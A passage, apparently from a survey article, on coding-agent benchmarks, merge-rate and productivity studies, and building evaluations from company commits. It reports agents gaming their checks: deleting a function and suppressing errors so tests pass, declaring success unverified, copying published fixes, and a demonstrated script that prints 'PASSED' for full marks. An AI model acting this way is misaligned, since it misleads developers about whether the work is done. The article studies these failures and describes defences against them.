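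The fall is still informative, because the agents had the same descriptions in both settings. Its size varied between projects. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. The 38.03% score is not comparable with the 97.00% that Vals AI reports for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, because that benchmark gives no credit for partly finished tasks. The highest share of milestones fully resolved in sequence was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro.

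Agents fixed new fail-to-pass tests at a fairly steady rate as they worked through a project, while precision levelled off. They could still add what the next milestone required, but they kept breaking other things and often left them broken. In about 57% of the recorded failures for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent attempted the right change but got the logic wrong.

A milestone in nushell, a command-line shell, shows how a patch can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. The milestone required an error message when somebody used `break` outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checked for loops, and it suppressed the error in many other places. The tests passed because older code happened to catch the misplaced `break`. Developers who later needed the deleted function would have had to write it again.

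In *EvoClaw*, which uses the benchmark's earlier name, Deng and Chen extended the trend for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that its score would level off at about 45%. This estimate is weak because the formula they fitted has a built-in ceiling and each project has only 9 to 23 milestones.

### SWE-EVO and the effect of size

Long projects are also hard because the tasks are bigger. *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the effect of size alone. An agent gets the release notes for the next version of a project and has to make all the changes at once, in 21 files on average. The code is reset after every task, so mistakes in one task don't carry over to the next.

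GPT-5 resolved 21% of the 48 tasks, compared with 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Large jobs can therefore make scores much lower even without accumulated errors, although the release notes may also be less detailed than a good issue. The 11 models ranked in much the same order as on SWE-bench. Pham and colleagues give partial credit using a Fix Rate, the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. The rate drops to zero if the agent breaks anything, so the agent that scores 68% in the example above would have a Fix Rate of zero.

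### Poor design or undetected mistakes

An agent might struggle with its own code because the code is badly organised or because it is already broken. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how code changes as an agent extends its own program. In each of the 36 problems, the agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it at two to seven further checkpoints. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise it. One program searches Python files at first and has to support five more languages by the end. Adding them is much harder if the first version mixed Python's rules into every part of the code.

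Part of the evaluation measures erosion, the tendency for a program's logic to pile up in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the repositories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240.

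Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the human projects. That comparison is less reliable because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while two commits sampled from a human project may be separated by any amount of work.

Cleaner code didn't make the agents more successful. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that passed all current and earlier tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The benefits of better structure may take more than a few checkpoints to appear, or the erosion score may miss the parts of a design that matter.

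Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 series of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, and 14.0 points lower when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

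The gap disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all its tests. After leaving out tasks that earlier work had solved, Pan and colleagues found that agents scored 2.7 points higher on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. But in two-thirds of cases the agent started from code that failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with all tests passing.

Three changes are too few for a bad design to do much damage, and most of the projects were small. But Cuadron and Gupta found similar results with longer chains. When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of at most 4 points for any model. For agents that continue their own work, undetected mistakes therefore seem to do more harm than poor structure. Poor structure may be a bigger problem for people who have to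 read the code, and it is one reason maintainers reject patches that pass the tests.

Agents rarely go back and find these mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested ten agents on features that grow over 2 to 10 stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which covers 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, reports that failing agents often stopped early and announced success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

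### Objections to sequence benchmarks

Many of these benchmarks take their requirements from tests. In SWE-CI, the architect can read tests that developers wrote months after the starting version, while a real team has to plan its work without them. For BOBA, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and models from three families checked that each request covered what the tests required. Taking requirements from tests makes the goal clearer than it often is in practice, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents handle vague plans.

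Faulty tests also distort results more in a sequence. If 1% of requests have a test that rejects correct work, about 18% of 20-request chains contain at least one such request. Some of the chains that no model completed may have included such a test, although Cuadron and Gupta confirmed that the developers' own code passed all the tests.

These benchmarks often use few projects. SWE-Milestone and SWE-EVO each use seven, and 26 of SWE-EVO's 48 tasks come from one project, DVC. Cuadron and Gupta put the margin of error at about 30 points for SWE-Milestone and 6 points for their own benchmark. The fall in SWE-Milestone scores is more certain than the 30-point margin suggests, because isolated scores were high in all seven projects. However, the selection of commits may exaggerate the fall. In scikit-learn, DeepCommit kept 201 of the 373 commits that a human annotator had grouped into milestones,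 and it tended to leave out small, independent changes, which are less likely to pass errors on to later changes.

Another objection is that nobody corrects the agents. A developer who saw an empty refunds page would report it before asking for anything else. Cuadron and Gupta tested a minimal form of correction. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

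More detailed feedback helped agents repair more of their mistakes. They repaired between a tenth and a third after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. A maintainer's explanation of the problem might help even more, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. Agents can't yet replace that person, since models asked to judge finished work were right 53% of the time.

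Scores on some of these benchmarks have also risen quickly with newer models. In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2% of BOBA's chains, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7%. The models in SWE-Milestone are older than both, so current agents could probably score well above 38.03%.

SlopCodeBench shows much less progress. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict result, passing all current and earlier tests at 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.33%), three more than GPT-5.5. One early mistake can fail every later checkpoint under this rule, so the strict score may hide some improvement. Scores that exclude earlier tests rose only a little more, from 28.1% for GPT-5.5 to 32.14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

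Models that score about the same on single changes can also score differently on long sequences. On single BOBA requests that started from the developers' code, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 95.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5 94.8%. On whole chains, Opus 5 completed 61.6% and Fable 5 completed 51.5%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with changing requirements, found that models can rank differently on single rounds than on continuing work.

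## Merge rates and developer productivity in everyday use

Benchmarks fix the task in advance and give the agent little or no help. In everyday use, a developer chooses which tasks to assign, corrects the agent along the way and can reject the result. Testing whether benchmark scores predict performance under those conditions requires data from real projects. The largest source is GitHub, where coding agents have opened millions of pull requests.

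### Pull requests opened by agents

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 of these pull requests in a dataset called AIDev. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A later version has 932,791 pull requests. According to *Will It Survive?* (2026), Codex accounts for 87% of them and Claude Code for less than 1%, so an average over the whole dataset mostly describes Codex.

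Many studies therefore use smaller samples from popular projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 61% of them.

An agent's acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports rates of 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code and 45% for Copilot. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, also used the AIDev dataset, but kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on. In their sample, the rates were 77.9% for Codex and 68.0% for Copilot, a gap of 10 points instead of 38. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports the highest rate for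 Claude.

In Pinna and colleagues' sample, the type of work mattered more for acceptance than the choice between Codex and Copilot. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, but 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. An agent that people use mostly for documentation will therefore look better than one they use for features. SWE-bench includes almost no documentation work, which is one reason not to compare its scores directly with these rates.

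Pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with whether the code works. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or a build or test failed. A benchmark would detect only the build and test failures. Another study in the same summary found that functional failures dominated, but it covered only rejected pull requests with review comments, which excludes those that everyone ignored.

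Li and colleagues found that maintainers of popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same repositories. Watanabe and colleagues found the same for Claude Code when they compared its pull requests with human ones from the same developers and projects.

### Why a merge rate is not a success rate

A merge rate leaves out every attempt that never became a pull request. Suppose two agents each write a good change in 60 of 100 attempts. Developers using agent A discard 30 of its 40 bad changes before opening a pull request, while agent B opens one for every attempt. If maintainers merge only the good changes, agent A's merge rate is 60/70, or 86%, and agent B's is 60%.

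Developers using Codex review its work before opening a pull request, according to *Will It Survive?*. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how Copilot's agent works on an issue that a maintainer assigns to it and opens the pull request itself. More of Copilot's failures therefore end up in the pull request data, which could explain much of its lower merge rate.

A merge doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code, either. AIDev identifies agents by signs such as a branch name or a co-author line, and a developer may have rewritten half the change before submitting it.

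Developers often merge their own pull requests without anyone else reviewing them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests from developers who used Claude Code. In 95% of them, the person who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Merging one's own work is a much easier standard to meet than the one maintainers applied in METR's study.

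When someone other than the contributor decides whether to merge a pull request, personal connections affect the decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests by Tsay and colleagues, which found that having worked with a project before, or knowing its maintainers, raised a contributor's chances more than including tests did. The review also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

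### Experiments with programmers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets help from which model. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models with higher benchmark scores make programmers more productive. Its 243 participants, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as they could. Some tasks came from HumanEval, and others involved rearranging data or editing existing code. Each participant worked either without a model or with one of seven, which offered autocomplete suggestions or answered questions in a chat window. The model didn't see the task unless the participant typed it in.

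Participants generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, whether they used autocomplete or chat, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score. How often participants accepted a model's suggestions didn't reflect how well they did with it, so their preferences were a worse guide than benchmarks. These results are good evidence that benchmarks track usefulness, but the models were far apart in ability and the tasks were closer to HumanEval than to work in a large repository.

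One reason why gains may not be proportional is that using a model takes time. If a task takes t minutes by hand, prompting the agent and checking its work takes h minutes, and the work is usable with probability p, the expected time with the agent is

h + (1 − p)t.

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and the developer starts again by hand after a failure. If prompting and checking take 20 minutes, the expected time is 50 minutes, but if they take 40 minutes, it is 70, longer than working alone. A better model that succeeds 60% of the time saves 6 minutes in both cases, so the developer in the second case still needs 64 minutes on average, more than without the agent.

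*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

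METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR's February 2026 update gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
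| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but neither is statistically significant. They probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time.

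METR calls the new data very weak evidence for how much the benefit has grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Assumptions chosen to favor a large effect give a speedup of about 20%, compared with an overall estimate of 6%.

These trials compare developers working with and without AI, so they can't show whether a ten-point lead on a benchmark makes a difference. Their results did shift from a slowdown to a probable speedup as benchmark scores rose, but developers also gained experience with the tools over the same period.

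Other evidence supports the same trend but is hard to convert into a rate. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The 2025 trial is a reason to distrust such estimates. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, but others at METR disagree.

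### Losing and regaining a stronger model

A US export control directive unintentionally created a more direct test. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the cutoff with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

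The study subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Fable 5 users to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched to a newer Claude model. Across five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The number of pull requests merged per week didn't change significantly either.

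But merge rates had almost no room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of these developers merged every one. The Fable 5 result is also less precise than it looks, because developers didn't use the model for every pull request. For those that did use it, the estimated gain is 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0). Only about 7% of these developers' pull requests had gone unmerged before the release, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower merge rate to every pull request being merged.

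Hua therefore checked outcomes that had more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't change significantly after an upgrade. The share with a failed automated check didn't change significantly either (0.3 percentage points, −1.4 to +2.0). These results make it harder to attribute the lack of improvement entirely to the high starting point.

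Hua's main explanation is that developers were already giving agents only tasks that the older model could do. The length of pull request descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features stayed about the same after an upgrade, so developers don't seem to have moved on to harder work. One week may be too short for them to do so, since people need time to find out what a new model can do. The data also don't record how long a developer spent on each change. If Fable 5 got a change right immediately and Opus 4.8 needed an hour of corrections, each would count as one merged pull request.

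### Offline scores and live use in coding tools

Companies that make coding tools can see some of what GitHub doesn't record, such as which suggestions people reject. They can also run A/B tests, which give different models to randomly chosen users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on five internal Microsoft benchmarks with A/B test results for 20 candidate models that suggest edits while a developer types.

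None of the tested correlations between benchmark scores and live results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores on an adapted version of HumanEval had rank correlations of only 0.07 to 0.36 with the amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept. Models with higher scores on a benchmark of common editing situations tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the project's two phases.

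This is a fairly weak test, because each correlation is based on at most ten experiments and the candidates were versions of the same system. It also concerns short suggestions rather than agents. Microsoft sells Copilot, but it has little to gain from reporting that its own benchmarks predict poorly.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) collected star ratings from people using the OpenHands agent for their own work, in a study of 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task. METR's maintainers also found GPT-5's code lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models.

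Larger differences between models did show up in everyday use. Switching to a stronger model raised satisfaction by 6–8%, while changing the agent's planning or memory changed it by less than 3%. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained another model to predict the missing ratings. Six of the ten researchers are affiliated with the company behind OpenHands.

Developers' preferences in live use can differ even more from test scores. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by which of their code suggestions developers choose. Its ranking correlated at 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks, but at 0.62 with a ranking based on people's votes on chatbot answers to coding questions. The low correlations may partly reflect flaws in preferences as a measure, since preferences didn't match performance in RealHumanEval.

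Cursor has gone further in using live data to choose models. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, its engineers O'Keefe and Volkov compared models on hundreds of thousands of requests. They counted it as a good sign if the user moved on to the next task and a bad sign if the user corrected the agent. No model was best at everything. For example, Fable was strongest at debugging and visual work, while Opus did well on database queries and performance. A single benchmark score can't show these differences. However, Cursor sells the router that these comparisons support, and the announcement doesn't include the data.

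Cursor also has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses vague requests from real sessions. Anthropic's marketing article *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor built it after noticing that public scores and developers' reactions "had stopped lining up". Cursor has published a chart to argue that CursorBench agrees better with live results. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) objects that outsiders can't verify this, and that CursorBench measures how well a model works inside Cursor's product.

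Scores on public benchmarks still generally rise with scores on CursorBench. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's three successive models scored 38.0%, 44.2% and 61.3% on CursorBench, and 56.9%, 65.9% and 73.7% on the multilingual version of SWE-bench. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also reports that Cursor users accept more code from expensive models, which may partly reflect the tasks they choose those models for.

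### When a score understates an agent's usefulness

A benchmark usually gives an agent one request and no follow-up messages. OpenHands users sent a median of 10 messages per session, so they had many chances to clear up a misunderstanding.

In the BOBA experiments, one message naming the failing test let agents repair a quarter to a half of their mistakes. At that rate, an agent that gets 50% of tasks right at first would end up with 62.5% to 75%. Prompting for and checking each correction takes time, so a higher final success rate doesn't always make a developer faster.

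Everyday requests are also easier on average than many benchmark tasks. Cursor trained a system to predict whether a user would be satisfied with the agent's response. A positive sign from the user followed 71% of the requests the system rated least likely to succeed and 96% of those it rated most likely to succeed. By comparison, the best score on Cursor's *CursorBench 4.1* in December 2026 was 65.4%. The figures measure different things, since a user may move on without noticing a bug, and live requests include jobs as simple as making a commit.

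Developers can also benefit from an agent that can't finish a task alone. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. On the rest, an agent might find the relevant file or write a first draft, but a benchmark that counts only finished patches would count neither.

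## How to build an evaluation from real commits

A team that wants to know how well an agent will handle its code can build tasks from its own commit history. Suppose a developer at the online shop typed "order total still counts cancelled lines, fix it" into a coding assistant, and a maintainer merged the resulting commit. To turn that commit into a task, the team needs the developer's request, the code without the fix, and a way to judge another agent's patch.

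In *ProdCodeBench*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta, using developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant in a very large company repository. They call their revised method REAP and used it to build Harvest, a 132-task benchmark.

### Sampling the commits

A team that wants to forecast how much of its work an agent can finish should draw commits at random, or a set number from each kind of work. It should also record how many commits it discards at each step and why. REAP starts with tens of thousands of candidate changes and keeps hundreds at most, so its filters affect the result far more than the first draw does.

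Choosing between models requires a different sample. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes another Meta system, in which an agent searches for merged changes and revises the search until stronger models beat weaker ones by at least 5 points. For one group of developers, Claude Opus 4.7 at first passed 70% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then searched for larger changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines, and replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. On the revised set, Opus passed 67% and Sonnet 59%. The new tasks separate the two models better, but these pass rates describe performance on large changes rather than on the group's ordinary work.

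### Recovering the original request

Meta's code editor records every keystroke and logs when a developer accepts AI-written code that stays in the final commit. REAP uses this log to trace a merged change back to the conversation that produced it. It keeps only changes that came from a single conversation in which the developer sent a single message, because otherwise the task could leave out something the developer said elsewhere.

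The agent receives the developer's exact words, which often assume knowledge of the company. Developers write "GK" for "gatekeeper", an internal name for a switch that turns features on and off, or ask the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code.

REAP then removes three kinds of request:

- automated messages, such as instructions to summarise a conversation
- requests that refer to the solution by its number, since the agent could look it up
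- work that automated tests can't judge, such as documentation, purely visual changes and writing tests

A language model decides which requests are testable. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its decisions and agreed with 29. In the other case, a developer had reported a possible bug without asking for a fix.

Most teams don't have logs like these and would have to use a commit's title and summary, as Shahidi and colleagues did. People write those for reviewers and may leave out details that an agent needs. Engineers at Meta reviewed 30 of the resulting tasks and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Four of the poor tasks had unclear or incomplete requests.

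A team can test whether a request is complete by asking someone to work from it. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, they gave each rewritten description to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution. They kept the rewrite only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. One test required the name of a Mac application to be "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". The repaired description includes an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, about two hours per task.

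A completed description is fairer to the agent but less like what developers type, and Kim and colleagues found that realistic wording lowers scores. A team could keep both versions, using the developer's wording to predict everyday performance and the completed description to test whether the agent can write the code.

### Restoring the earlier code

For a small project, the team can return the repository to the commit before the fix, as SWE-bench does. Jha and colleagues explain why this fails in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects:

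- Code search and navigation run as shared services that index the latest code and keep little history.
- Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days.
- The indexes that build tools and type checkers rely on expire within days or weeks, and current tools may be unable to rebuild them for old code.
- Company rules may forbid running outdated code near live services.

REAP therefore starts from the current code and reverses only the change's edits. In the shop, this would remove the check for cancelled lines from `order_total` but keep every later improvement. If somebody has since rewritten the same lines, the edits may not reverse cleanly, and REAP drops the task. It probably loses more tasks from files that developers change often.

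Backing out a change also leaves later code that the agent can copy, a problem that HumanEvo measured. Using recent commits reduces this risk because such code has had less time to appear.

The restored code may still differ from what the developer had open. Jha and colleagues plan to save developers' uncommitted edits too, since the assistant could see those when it answered. Because REAP restores the code for every task, it can't measure the accumulated mistakes that SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone were built to find.

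### Keeping the solution out of reach

An agent with web access can still find the fix online after later commits are deleted from the repository's history. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified. In early runs with web access, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except to the model.

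Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution word for word in 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. If the model attempted all 731 tasks in the benchmark, the 114 lost successes would lower its score by about 16 percentage points, although some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

An agent can also affect its own marking. The original SWE-bench Pro setup ran the tests in the same container the agent had used (an isolated copy of the project and its tools). Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without fixing anything. Real agents that couldn't download a library did something similar by forging a version of it outside their patch. The solution is to save only the agent's patch, apply it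 to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there.

A company's own tools can also leak answers. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for showing local edits might display the backed-out change, and the agent would only need to restore it.

Blocking the internet makes the test less realistic, because a developer's agent can normally read a library's documentation. A team could therefore store the relevant documentation in the task environment.

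### Choosing tests and finding unstable ones

Running every test in a monorepo for every patch would take too much compute. REAP first retrieves tests that are probably related to the change and drops any that are already failing, disabled or known to be unstable. An agent then reads the code to judge whether the change could affect each remaining test. The researchers checked 15 of these judgements and agreed with 12. In the other three, the agent had rejected two relevant tests and accepted one unrelated test.

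REAP runs the selected tests several times on the code with and without the change. This sorts them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and removes those with inconsistent results. A few runs will miss some unstable tests. For example, a test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three runs in a row.

The team should then check that the reference patch passes the tests and an empty patch fails them. Every task in the repaired SWE-bench Pro meets both conditions, and an agent that made no edits scored 0.0% on Meta's benchmark. These checks don't show whether the tests would accept a different correct patch or catch a subtly wrong one. Finding that out requires additional tests of the kind UTBoost and PROBE use.

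Choosing tests this way also changes the mix of tasks. REAP's relevance filter keeps about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of tasks that remove unused code, because deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

### The same patch on different machines

A test can also give different results on different machines. Chen, Sun and colleagues measured this in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), a study of three benchmarks that ask agents to make code run faster. They ran 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, then checked whether each patch still met the rule its benchmark had used to accept the task.

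| Benchmark | Tasks | Gave a usable result every time | Faster than the old code every time | Met the benchmark's rule every time | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied the least. Its reference patches barely change the running time, so a tiny fluctuation can hide the improvement. SWE-Perf times a project's ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the patch made faster. GSO's patches save much more time, but its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, so a single test that falls short can disqualify a task.

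Requiring a patch to succeed in all twelve runs is a strict standard. If runs were independent, a patch that met its rule in 95% of runs would have only a 54% chance of meeting it in all twelve. Speed also varies more between runs than test results do, so these figures don't mean that most SWE-bench tasks are unstable.

But some of the failures had causes that could affect any benchmark, including missing libraries, missing outside data and an instruction that one type of processor didn't support. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, faults in the marking programs or environments were the main problem in 247 of the 480 tasks they fixed or discarded. One testing tool, for example, started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed.

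### Judging what tests can't

The version of `order_total` that deletes cancelled lines would pass the developer's test. To catch such faults, the team needs a reviewer or a list of criteria such as "calculating a total must not change the order". FrontierCode's rubrics use criteria of this kind.

A language model can apply the criteria, but the team has to test the model as well. Shahidi and colleagues had no fail-to-pass tests for their tasks, so they had GPT-5.5 compare each patch with the merged one and score it out of 100. The pass mark was between 60 and 80, depending on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 58 of the verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 had failed a patch for missing details that weren't in the request.

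They also gave the grader deliberately bad patches. It never passed a patch that only added a comment or one written for another task, but it passed between 8% and 28% of patches that contained only half of the files in the merged change.

On two related benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 graded agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but both ranked them in the same order. A language-model grader may therefore be good enough for comparing agents, but the percentage that pass depends heavily on the grader and the pass mark. To use that percentage as a forecast, a team would need to compare the grader's results with its own maintainers' decisions.

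### What Harvest leaves out

Harvest includes only changes that an AI assistant had helped write and that the company had merged. It therefore leaves out requests where the assistant produced nothing useful, and those requests were probably harder on average. The assistant had written every character of about 65% of the changes in the benchmark's first version. Jha and colleagues point out that such tasks partly test whether a model can reproduce a solution that it, or a related model, has already found.

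The single-message rule also removes work that needed corrections or long debugging. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to include some of this work by rebuilding sessions in which a developer had sent several messages. A language model plays the developer and sends a correction only if the agent's progress calls for it. The benchmark scores the final code and also counts the corrections, because an agent that needs fewer is more useful.

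Wu and colleagues turned only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks. They rejected sessions that depended mainly on private passwords, live services or managing pull requests, and sessions in which a person wrote most of the final change. Adding conversations makes the tasks more realistic, but the sample still leaves out most real sessions.

### Solve rates and the effect of the harness

The first version of Meta's benchmark covered seven programming languages, and its most common tasks were bug fixes, feature requests and refactoring. The five models tested solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Harvest's 132 tasks. Even the best of these rates is lower than one might expect, since an assistant had already helped produce an accepted solution to every task. Part of the shortfall may come from tests that reject solutions different from the accepted one, or from information that the original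 assistant had and the new agent lacked.

An agent's tools can greatly affect how well it performs in an unfamiliar company repository. Jha and colleagues compared a basic harness with one that had about three times as many tools, including code navigation and error checking. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex with the basic harness, but both models did better with the fuller one and performed similarly. With the basic harness, GPT-5.1 Codex often reached its step limit before finishing, and searches made up 48.5% of its tool calls, compared with 11.6% with the fuller harness.

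Developers at Meta also write files that explain a project's conventions and build system. Giving these to the agent raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in the basic harness, or about eight of the 132 tasks.

Liu and Han found much smaller effects on public code. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result for a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the result for 26%. No harness was best for every model.

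In one exception, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches its length limit. Some of the larger differences in other studies may come from how well a harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han note that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

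These findings don't necessarily conflict with Meta's. Liu and Han compared three finished products on public Python projects that an agent can search with ordinary commands, while Meta compared a limited harness with a full one in a repository that relies on internal tools. A team should therefore run its evaluation in the harness its developers will use.

The evaluation should also record how many tokens each run uses, which can vary more than the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% using 256.9 million input tokens in one harness and 57.8% using 3.9 million in another.

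### How precise a score from 132 tasks is

Even a perfectly fair set of tasks is only a sample. If a model solves a share p of n randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.58 × 0.42/132) ≈ 0.043,

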